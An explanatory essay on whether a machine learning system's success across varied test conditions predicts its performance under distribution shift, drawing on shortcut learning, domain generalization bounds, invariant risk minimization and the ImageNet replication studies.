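# Does skill across varied conditions predict how a machine learning system performs under distribution shift?

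## What it means to test a skill under varied conditions

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers train it on data such as photographs labelled with the animal in each, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. They then measure its performance on a test set, which consists of examples they kept back. People later use the system, usually in a setting that differs in some way from the one the examples came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from any other source are called out-of-distribution.

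Developers can seldom test a system in every setting where it will be used, but they often have a record of its success in several other settings. It is natural to expect such a system to cope with the next setting too, and people often judge each other's skills in the same way.

Suppose an archer hits the middle of a target twenty times in a row, always from 18 metres and in still air. The archer may know how to allow for distance and wind, may have memorised a single posture and aim, or may be lining up the bow with a stain on the wall behind the target. Twenty more arrows from the same spot would not show which explanation is right. Suppose the archer then shoots at a smaller target from 30 metres, in an open field on a breezy day. If the arrows still hit, neither the memorised aim nor the stain can explain it. In the remaining explanations, the archer adjusts to circumstances, so we would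 also expect a hit from 25 metres in a different breeze.

A gale is another matter. The archer may handle breezes with a rule of thumb, so many centimetres to the left for so much movement in the flag, and the rule may break down once the wind is strong enough to push the bow arm about. Hits in light wind fit the rule of thumb exactly as well as they fit a fuller skill. Varied testing removes only those explanations that would have failed somewhere in the range tried. (How many conditions one needs, and how somebody should have picked them, is a statistical question with its own answer.)

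From here on, a condition means one setting in which a system is trained, tested or used, such as a wind speed, a hospital or a level of a game. A shortcut, like the stain on the wall, is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training conditions but not in others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The researchers trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where the shapes sat. At least three rules would have worked on the original layout: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels,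 since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, the rule the researchers intended.

### Three ways the data can change

The data in any condition follow a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and their correct answers y. This distribution equals p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. It also equals p(y) · p(x|y). The main kinds of distribution shift correspond to changes in these factors.

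In the first kind, often called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of them. The correct label is still "dog", but the pixels are unlike anything in the training set.

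Label shift changes p(y), how often each answer occurs, but not what each class looks like. For example, a program might be trained to identify hair colour from portraits in Italy and then used in Norway. Blond hair looks the same in both countries but is more common in Norway. If the program classifies unclear pictures as dark-haired because dark hair is more common in Italy, it will label too many people in Norway as dark-haired.

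Concept shift changes p(y|x), the relation between input and output. The same fever and headache may usually be caused by influenza in one region and malaria in another. This is the worst of the three shifts for a system with a good record, since an answer that was right before is now wrong for an identical input. An archer who picks up a stronger bow faces the same problem, because the old aim now sends the arrow high.

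The division between these kinds of shift does not cover every case. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the new inputs lie where there were no training inputs, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one. The claim that "only the inputs changed" between photographs and drawings of dogs therefore relies on knowledge about dogs that the training data cannot supply. Real shifts also tend to mix the kinds. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, compare collections of gut images from swallowable cameras. The collections differ in camera, hospital, how common each finding is and how doctors labelled it.

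### Between, beyond and recombined

How far the new condition is from the training conditions matters at least as much as the kind of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Night is an extrapolation for that model because it falls outside the range of conditions in the training data. If the model had been trained on images from both noon and midnight, dusk would be an interpolation, a condition inside that range. A new condition can also combine familiar factors in a new way, such as snow at night for a model trained on snow by day and dry roads by night.

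Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested new combinations, interpolation and extrapolation separately. They used images fully determined by a few factors, such as shape, size and colour, and had models predict those factors from the image. For new combinations, a model might train on small hearts and large squares and then be tested on large hearts and small squares. For interpolation, they left values in the middle of a factor's range out of training, and for extrapolation they left out values at the top. Across 17 learning methods and more than 2,000 trained models, scores on the most realistic images were much lower in all three tests than on a random split. On one set of simple computer-drawn rooms, the models largely succeeded at new combinations and interpolation, but not at extrapolation.

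When shown a size larger than any in training, the models tended to report one within the training range, shifted towards the training average. They still judged the other, familiar factors in the same picture fairly accurately. These models were small by present standards, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. For combinations at least, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that adding more images of the same kind did not help vision models with unseen combinations, whereas adding new values and new pairings did.

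Sometimes an opponent chooses the conditions. If a rival may set the distance and the wind after watching the archer practise, the archer's average over past conditions loses most of its value, because the rival will look for the worst one. The same holds for a program that plays games against people, or one that answers users who keep rewording a request until the program makes a mistake. The condition that makes the system fail can lie well inside the familiar range.

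### Tests, from mild to severe

The mildest test is a random split. Developers shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give sufficient conditions for treating the score as an estimate of future error: the test examples did not influence the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Future examples must also come from that distribution, and a new condition breaks this requirement. A random split also cannot distinguish between rules that give the same answers on familiar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The copies scored about equally on the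 random split but behaved differently under harder tests.

In a more demanding test, developers keep one whole condition out of training, such as one hospital or one style of picture. This held-out condition stands in for an unfamiliar one. A leave-one-condition-out test does this with each condition in turn, training on all the others each time. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports such results for a collection with four styles of picture. Accuracy was 97% when photographs were held out, 86% for paintings, 80% for cartoons and 77% for sketches. Reporting only the average would hide this twenty-point spread, which suggests that accuracy on a fifth style might also be far from the average.

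The network that scored 97% had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it saw the other three styles, so photographs were not truly a held-out condition. When Yu and colleagues froze that earlier learning and retrained only the last layer, accuracy stayed at 98% on photographs but fell to 46% on sketches. Information also leaks when researchers try many settings and keep the one that does best on the held-out condition. Judging each trained model on three unfamiliar conditions instead of one reduced the advantage from this selection by between 35% and 79%. With today's very large training sets, the hardest part can be establishing whether a condition is new at all.

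An independent external test uses data that other people collected with their own equipment and for their own purposes. It exposes practices common to all of the developer's own conditions, which rotating among those conditions cannot reveal, but it adds only one more setting. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a result carries over only if the test setting is connected in some way to the setting of use. It recommends that regulators require stated limits on tasks, populations, languages and tools, with evidence linking the tests to those limits.

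The last kind of test is the deliberate stress test, which is designed to find failures. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three forms: scoring subgroups separately, changing the test data in a chosen way (such as adding noise to images), and altering one detail of a single input to check whether the output changes when it should not. The order of severity is rough. For example, testing a model on held-out sketches after training it on photographs can be a harder test than testing a medical model on data from an external hospital with the same scanner.

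### Level, drop and ranking

People use a test record to predict how well a system will perform in a new condition (will it be right 80% of the time?), how far its performance will drop from familiar conditions, or which of several systems will do best. A record can predict one of these well and the others poorly. Here are invented scores, in percent correct, for three systems.

| System | Average over tested conditions | New condition | Drop |
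|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| C | 80 | 54 | 26 |

A buyer could use the old scores to pick A, the best of the three systems in the new condition, but could not tell from them that all three would score below 80% there. Estimating a fourth system's new score from its old one requires first testing a few systems in the new condition. When the new scores of A, B and C are plotted against their old scores, the points lie on a straight line, which gives an estimate of about 67% for a system with an old score of 88%. Image classifiers often fall along such lines, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

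The pattern in the table can also appear in real contests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a 2025 competition for AI agents in which, on the planning task, teams' rankings on the public test correlated with their rankings on a private one, although the average private score was 11.3 points lower. Rankings can also change under new conditions. Hanson and Jha trained 11 image models on gut-camera pictures from a Norwegian hospital and tested them on pictures from Germany and Delhi. The Norwegian ranking agreed fairly well with the German one (a rank correlation of 0.70) but barely with the Delhi one (0.19). The top model in Norway was also first in Germany but fifth in Delhi, so choosing a model for Delhi by the Norwegian ranking would have missed the best one, which had placed seventh in Norway. These correlations are uncertain because there were only 11 models, and even the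 rankings from two halves of the Norwegian data had a correlation of only 0.57.

That comparison uses correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Rank correlation uses only their order. Correlation doesn't measure how high or low the numbers are overall, so the invented systems above have a perfect correlation of 1 even though each lost at least 20 points.

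With two other measures, a model can't score well just by giving the most common answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. If 95% of a group is healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy has 95% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep a high AUC in a new hospital and still raise far too many alarms if its scores have all risen and the alarm threshold hasn't changed.

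### Four questions for every case

We can ask the same four questions about hospitals, weather models and robots. What conditions varied in training and testing? What was new afterwards? What did people expect from the earlier results? What happened? We can first try these questions on two experiments with real archers.

Nabavinik, Abaszadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Especial Skills in Experienced Archers*, tested ten Iranian archers who had done at least 90% of their practice from 18 metres, so their practice had hardly varied. The archers also shot from six other distances between 15 and 21 metres, which were new or nearly new to them. They averaged 9.36 points out of 10 per arrow from 18 metres, but 7.42 from 19 metres and 8.10 from 17 metres, although one would expect them to score at least as well on a shorter shot.

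In *Specificity vs. Generalizability*, Czyż and Moss (2016) tested ten male archers at the four distances they practised for competition (30, 50, 70 and 90 metres) and at sixteen other distances. If practice had produced extra skill at the four practised distances, the scores there should have been above a line fitted to the other sixteen. Only the 70-metre score reliably was, and the men may have practised that distance more because it is the only one shot at the Olympics. Eight women showed no reliable advantage at any of their four competition distances.

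This comparison does not establish that practising at four distances, rather than one, gave these archers a general skill. It is between different people, the men recorded their own scores, and Nabavinik and colleagues point out that the larger scatter of long shots could hide a knack for a particular distance. The new distances were also a mild test, since twelve of the men's sixteen lay between distances they had practised and the other four were within eight metres of one.

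## How far success in tested conditions can support a prediction

An archer who shoots a hundred arrows from each of four distances gets a precise average for those distances. But for predicting performance at a fifth distance, the sample size is four distances, not 400 arrows, and even those four help only if the fifth has something in common with them.

### When the next condition is like the others

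Prediction is easiest when conditions are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, so nothing sets the next one apart from those already tested. Hospitals picked by lottery from a national register are exchangeable, but a hospital that agreed to take part only under pressure is not exchangeable with nine that volunteered.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, formalized a version of this case in which each condition is a random draw from one population of conditions, and each example is a random draw from its condition. They tested the idea on blood samples, treating each patient as a condition because the mix of cell measurements varies from patient to patient. The programs had to identify lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from a laboratory machine's measurements of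 thousands of cells per patient, and an expert's labels served as the correct answers. They trained the programs on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested them on 25 other patients. A program trained on the pooled cells mislabelled 1.41% of cells from the training patients and 2.32% from the new ones.

They also derived a bound on the gap between training error and average error in new conditions. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows. The other shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of patients, so quadrupling the number of patients would halve it. Adding more cells from the same patients would not change it.

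For a finished system, a simpler calculation is enough. Say that the system either passes or fails in each condition (a pass might mean at least 85% accuracy), and that it has passed in all n conditions tried. Let p be the share of the whole population of conditions in which it would fail. With independent draws, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is small if p is large. The 95% bound is the value of p at which the run of passes would have only a 5% chance:

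(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Conditions passed, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A system that fails in one hospital out of four could therefore still pass in ten hospitals in a row. That rate is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, but a buyer who needs evidence that the failure rate is below 5% has to see 59 passes in a row. Ten hospitals from one chain, with the same scanners and staff training, provide less evidence than ten unrelated hospitals. The count also starts again if the developers change the system after seeing a result.

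Accuracies hold more information than passes and failures. Imagine a system that scores 90%, 88%, 92%, 86% and 94% at five sites. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3.16. A 95% prediction interval for a sixth site is

90 ± 2.78 × 3.16 × √(1 + 1/5) = 90 ± 9.6

or roughly 80% to 100%. The factor 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the fact that five numbers give only a rough idea of the spread. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the sixth site's own departure from the mean and the 1/5 for uncertainty about the mean. A 95% confidence interval for the mean itself runs only from 86% to 94%, and it is easy to mistake that for a forecast about the next site. More sites would narrow the prediction interval, but only up to a point. With thirty sites and the same spread it would still run from about 83% to 97%.

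The calculation assumes that all six sites are independent draws from one population whose accuracies follow a bell curve. The bell curve can't be exactly right, because no site can score above 100%. The calculation also assumes that testers use about as many cases at the sixth site as at each of the others. With only 100 cases per site, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the five sites might not really differ at all. With 10,000 cases per site, chance would produce a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and adding more cases would barely improve the forecast.

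Exchangeability supports a rough prediction even without assuming a bell curve. Barring ties, the sixth site is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it has a one in six chance of scoring below all the others, which here means below 86%. The ranking doesn't show how far below. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) limits the likely shortfall with an inequality that holds for a distribution of any shape. With 95% confidence, the error in a new condition is at most the average error plus about 4.4 standard deviations. If the average error of 10% and the standard deviation of 3.16 points were exactly right for the whole population, the sixth site would score at least 76%, with the same confidence.

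All of these forecasts need scores from conditions that played no part in training. Li and colleagues point out that leaving out whole conditions gives an unbiased estimate of average error in new ones, while leaving out single examples from familiar conditions gives an estimate that is too rosy. (In a leave-one-condition-out test, the estimate strictly applies to systems trained on one condition fewer.)

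Scores from the training conditions support a much weaker prediction. Li and colleagues derive a bound that starts from average training error and holds for every model the developers might have ended up with. One of its terms is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of training conditions and the bound holds with confidence of at least 1 − 2δ. At 95% confidence and with ten conditions, this term alone is 1.4, although the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 7,900 conditions.

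Researchers often have data from only three or four conditions. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call it pointless to assume that the conditions come from a common population, because so few can hardly represent one. They ask instead how well a system does in the worst condition that could arise.

### When the next condition may be different

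Exchangeability fails when the new condition lies beyond the range of the old ones, when the world has changed since the tests, or when an opponent picks the condition. One can then try to measure how different the new condition is and limit the possible loss accordingly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of such a limit:

|acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′)

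In this inequality, acc(D) is a system's accuracy in the familiar condition D, and acc(D′) is its accuracy in the new condition D′. The distance d can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two conditions. The inequality holds because a correct answer is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than that distance.

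If d is 0.3, a system that scores 90% in D may score anything from 60% to 100% in D′. Between photographs and drawings, d is close to 1 because hardly any image could belong to both, so the inequality permits any score from 0% to 100%. Real models behave much more regularly than the inequality requires. Miller and colleagues found accuracy on the line under many shifts, and the inequality is consistent with this pattern but does not explain it.

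Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a tighter bound by considering only the events that matter for a given kind of system. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as unlabelled examples accumulate, it reads:

new error ≤ familiar error + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

The familiar error is the system's error rate in the old condition, which an ordinary test estimates.

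The middle term measures change in the inputs. H is the set of rules the system could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree on some share of the inputs, and that share may differ between the old condition and the new one. Half the divergence, ½ d(HΔH), is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. Researchers can estimate it without correct answers from the new condition by training a second classifier, of a kind that can represent those disagreements, to tell unlabelled old inputs from unlabelled new ones. Half the divergence is then 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's two error rates. If it mistakes 20% of the old inputs for new ones and 20% of the new for old, the result is 0.6, which adds 60 percentage points to the bound on the error.

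The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new conditions that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H does well in both conditions, so success in one is no reason to expect success in the other. Measuring λ requires correct answers from the new condition, which the developers lack.

The example of fever and headache shows why unlabelled data cannot replace labels. Suppose that patients in two regions have the same symptoms, but every case that would be influenza in one region is malaria in the other. The divergence is zero, but any rule's error rates in the two regions add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues are concerned with milder cases, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user, where λ should be small because people mostly agree about what is spam. Labelled data from several past conditions can support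 the belief that λ is small, since developers can check whether one rule does well in all of them. But developers must still assume that a new condition resembles the old ones to extend that finding to it.

### Coloured digits

A small artificial task shows how a prediction based on success in tested conditions can go wrong. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) trained programs to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They reversed a random quarter of the labels, so that a program going by shape could be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured every digit red or green so that colour matched the label in 90% of cases in one training condition, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test condition.

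| Rule | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Average of 1 and 2 | Reversed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Choosing the rule with the better average means choosing colour. Ordinary training does the same, because it minimises average error on the pooled data. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4% in the training conditions and 17.1% in the reversed one, far worse than guessing.

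The ten-point difference between the two training conditions was already a sign that colour's reliability, unlike shape's, depended on where the pictures came from. The total variation distance between condition 1 and the reversed condition is 0.8, so the inequality above permits accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%. The colour rule's accuracy falls by the full amount, while the shape rule's stays the same. No measure of distance between the two conditions can distinguish the rules, because the distance is the same for both.

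More conditions of the same kind would have added false confidence. If ten test conditions had colour accuracies spread evenly from 80% to 90%, the prediction interval for an eleventh would run from about 77% to 93%, and the reversed condition would lie far outside it. The interval would be calculated correctly, but it assumes that the eleventh condition comes from the same population as the other ten, and the reversed condition does not.

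Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, tested how much adding one training condition could help. They trained networks on the two original conditions alone, with a similar third condition in which colour was right 70% of the time, or with a reversed third condition in which colour was right only 20% of the time. They always tested the networks on the condition in which colour is right 10% of the time. Besides ordinary training, they tried GroupDRO, which trains for the worst training condition instead of the average.

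| Colour accuracy in the training conditions | Ordinary training, test accuracy | GroupDRO, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 16.3% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 52.6% | 71.4% |

These figures make both methods look better than they are, because the researchers used held-out data from the test condition to choose among trained versions, but comparing the rows is still informative. With the similar condition added, colour is right 80% of the time on average, compared with 75% for shape. With the reversed condition added, colour's average drops to 63%, so relying on shape gives better results even in ordinary training. Ordinary training reached only 52.6%, though, so it presumably still relied partly on colour. GroupDRO came close to the 75% that shape allows.

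Both of the lower rows have three training conditions, so the difference between them comes from which condition the researchers added. The most useful condition is one in which the suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, like moving the archer's target to a wall without the stain. But somebody has to suspect the shortcut first. Salaudeen and Koyejo think that many real benchmarks contain no harmful reversal of this kind, which would explain why ordinary training does so well on them.

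### Methods that look for stable relations

If variation between conditions reveals a shortcut, a training method might use that variation directly. Invariance methods try to do this by keeping the data from each condition separate and looking for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every condition.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method called invariant risk minimization. It splits a model into two parts, one that turns the input into features and one that turns the features into an answer. Training looks for features with low error for which the same second part is the best possible one in every training condition. Colour doesn't meet this requirement, because a red digit should lead to about 90% confidence in the label that goes with red in condition 1 but only about 80% in condition 2, so no single second part is best in both. Shape does meet it, since the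 right level of confidence is 75% in every condition. In practice, the method adds a penalty to the average error. The penalty grows with how steeply rescaling the model's output for any one condition alone would change the error in that condition.

On the coloured digits, the method scored 70.8% in the training conditions and 66.9% in the reversed one. Compared with ordinary training, its accuracy was about 17 points lower in the training conditions and about 50 points higher in the reversed one. A network given only grey digits, and so unable to use colour, scored 73.0% in the reversed condition.

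That success depends on how researchers tune the method. When Salaudeen and Koyejo chose among trained versions by their accuracy on data from the training conditions, as developers normally would, invariant risk minimization scored 10% in the reversed condition, the same as ordinary training. It scored 51% when they chose using data from the reversed condition. A developer with that data would already know about the problem with colour.

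Invariant risk minimization also needs enough training conditions, and tuning cannot make up for having too few. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model world in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while others relate to it differently in each condition. It proves that, for linear models, which add up weighted features, the method needs more training conditions than the changeable features have dimensions. Otherwise, some rule that uses the changeable features meets the method's requirement and has lower training error than the rule that ignores them, so the method selects the wrong rule even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

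An invented example shows how this happens. Two shortcuts are equally noisy, and each has a strength, a number for how strongly it points to the right answer. The strengths are 2 and 1 in condition 1, and 1 and 2 in condition 2. Each shortcut's strength changes between the conditions, which shows that it is unstable. The sum of the two shortcuts has strength 3 in both conditions, so it looks stable. In a new condition where both strengths are −1, the sum has strength −2 and points to the wrong answer.

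If that third condition had been part of training, no weighted combination of the two shortcuts would have looked stable, and the method would have had to drop both. A third condition with strengths 1.5 and 1.5 would not have helped, because it lies halfway between the first two and its strengths again sum to 3. The theorem excludes such special cases, but people who collect data may well run into them, since a new site is often a blend of the old ones. Colour in the digit task is a single shortcut, which may be why two conditions were enough there. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complicated data such as images to have far more changeable dimensions than there are training conditions.

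The problem is worse for nonlinear models, such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that uses only the stable features on inputs close to those of the training conditions and relies on shortcuts everywhere else. On the training data it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal rule, and when many dimensions can change, detecting the difference would take an enormous number of examples. In a sufficiently different condition it behaves like a model produced by ordinary training, and if the shortcuts reverse, it is wrong nearly every time. The proof shows that the method's objective cannot exclude such a rule, but it does not show that training will find one. Excluding it would require training conditions that nearly cover the range of possible conditions, and ordinary training should then do about as well as the method.

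Other methods protect only against stronger versions of the changes seen in training, rather than trying to remove every shortcut. Anchor regression, for instance, fits a linear model that should keep working if the differences between the training conditions become several times larger. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) examines what happens when the new condition also differs in a direction in which the training conditions did not. In the paper's linear setting, the training data determine the true effect of the inputs only along the directions in which the conditions varied. Along any other direction, several different effects fit the data equally well.

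They tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting the activity of each of 28 target genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined untreated cells with cells in which biologists had switched off one of the three predictor genes. Anchor regression and a related method called DRIG had the lowest errors when the test cells had the same gene switched off. Both did worse than ordinary least squares, the linear form of ordinary training, when the test data included cells with a different predictor gene switched off.

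Kostin and colleagues also tested their own method, which allows for changes in directions absent from training. In theory, if those changes may be large, the best linear model does not use the inputs along the unseen directions, even where they were informative in training. On the gene data, this more cautious method had lower errors than the others once unseen changes appeared, and its advantage grew as the share of test data with unseen changes increased. But its users must specify in advance which new directions of change are possible and how large the changes might be.

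## Image classifiers tested on new collections of pictures

In the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers mainly on two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Research groups tuned their models against the same two test sets for almost ten years, which raised the worry that a model might do well on those pictures and worse on others of the same kind.

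In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by rebuilding both test sets. They took new pictures from the original sources, Tiny Images (a larger collection) for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet. From Flickr they used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Two graduate students took the role of the original CIFAR-10 labellers. For ImageNet, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures of a given class from grids of 48, as the makers of ImageNet had done. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

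Every model lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet models:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
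| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Choosing a model by its score on the original test set would have worked well, but that score would have overestimated its accuracy on new pictures by about ten points. Variety in the training data gave no obvious protection. ImageNet models did not cope better with new pictures than CIFAR-10 models, even though ImageNet covers a far wider range of scenes.

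Years of tuning against the old test sets cannot easily explain the drop. If tuning were the cause, the latest models should have dropped the most, since their makers had the most chances to adapt to the old pictures, but they dropped slightly less than the others. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by about one point at most.

Recht and colleagues found that one detail of data cleaning changed models' accuracy on new ImageNet pictures by about 14 points. For each candidate picture, they knew what share of crowd workers had picked it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, by setting different requirements for this share. When workers had picked the average picture 73% of the time, close to the figure for the original test set, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original.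 At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that noise in the selection process had made the new test set slightly harder than intended. Only about ten workers had judged whether each picture matched its label, so a picture that 60% of people would pick sometimes got eight votes out of ten and seemed easier than it was. The Flickr pool held many more hard pictures than ImageNet, which had already been through a similar filter, so more hard pictures entered the new test set by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average share who picked it was 85% for the original pictures and 81% for the new ones. They estimated that correcting for this difference left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.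 The models still ranked in almost the same order on both test sets.

### A line through thousands of models

Miller and colleagues studied how common this regularity is. They trained many models on data from one condition, varying the model type, amount of data, training length and random starting point. They then tested each model on one test set from the training condition and one from a new condition, and plotted the two scores against each other, with one point per model. In total they used more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to the best neural networks of 2021.

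The plots show accuracy on a probit scale instead of in percent. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve's area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model at 98% cannot gain another ten points, and a line that is straight in the middle of the percentage range has to bend near the top. The probit scale stretches both ends of the range, which brings the points much closer to a straight line.

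The table shows how well the line fits for several pairs of conditions. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Familiar condition | New condition | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
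| Wildlife cameras, models that first learned from ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, longer training, different settings and more pictures of the same kind only moved models along the line. Adding pictures raised both scores together, and even models trained on 1% of the pictures lay on the same line as models trained on all of them.

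For the rebuilt ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues had already fitted a line in plain percentages, which works nearly as well over the range of their models:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old test, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new one. It actually scored 67.0%. As with the invented systems A, B and C, the researchers could fit the line only after testing models in the new condition. They tested dozens, including ResNet-152. For CIFAR-10, the line uses 1.69 and 72.7 in place of 1.11 and 20.2.

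Anyone with enough labelled pictures to fit a line could also test ResNet-152 on them directly. The line is more useful for forecasting how later models will do, since a model that scores ten points higher on the old test should score about eleven points higher on the new one. It also makes unusual models easy to spot. These experiments varied the model but kept the pair of conditions fixed, so the line relating accuracy on ImageNet photographs to accuracy on newer photographs can't be used to predict the slope or height of the line for sketches.

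### Why the points line up

Recht and colleagues offered a simple illustration of how a line could arise. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty τ and every model has a skill s, and that the model classifies the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, this is a straight-line function of s for any test set, each with its own μ and σ, so the scores on two test sets lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. A harder test set lowers the line, and a wider spread of difficulty makes it flatter. The illustration depends on a single number describing everything a model can do, so it does not cover a model that does well by relying on backgrounds and fails when they change.

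Miller and colleagues analysed a case in which models can rely on different features. The data form two bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, one for each class, centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. In the new condition, the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, the second moves to the opposite point, and the spread becomes γσ. A linear model classifies a point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. If θ is the direction at right angles to that boundary, also of length 1, then

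probit of old accuracy = θ·μ / σ

probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) × (probit of old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term on the right gives a straight line with slope α/γ. The second differs from model to model and would scatter the points around that line. But in many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, and the scatter nearly vanishes. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 92%, and a model with 84.1% accuracy falls to about 76%.

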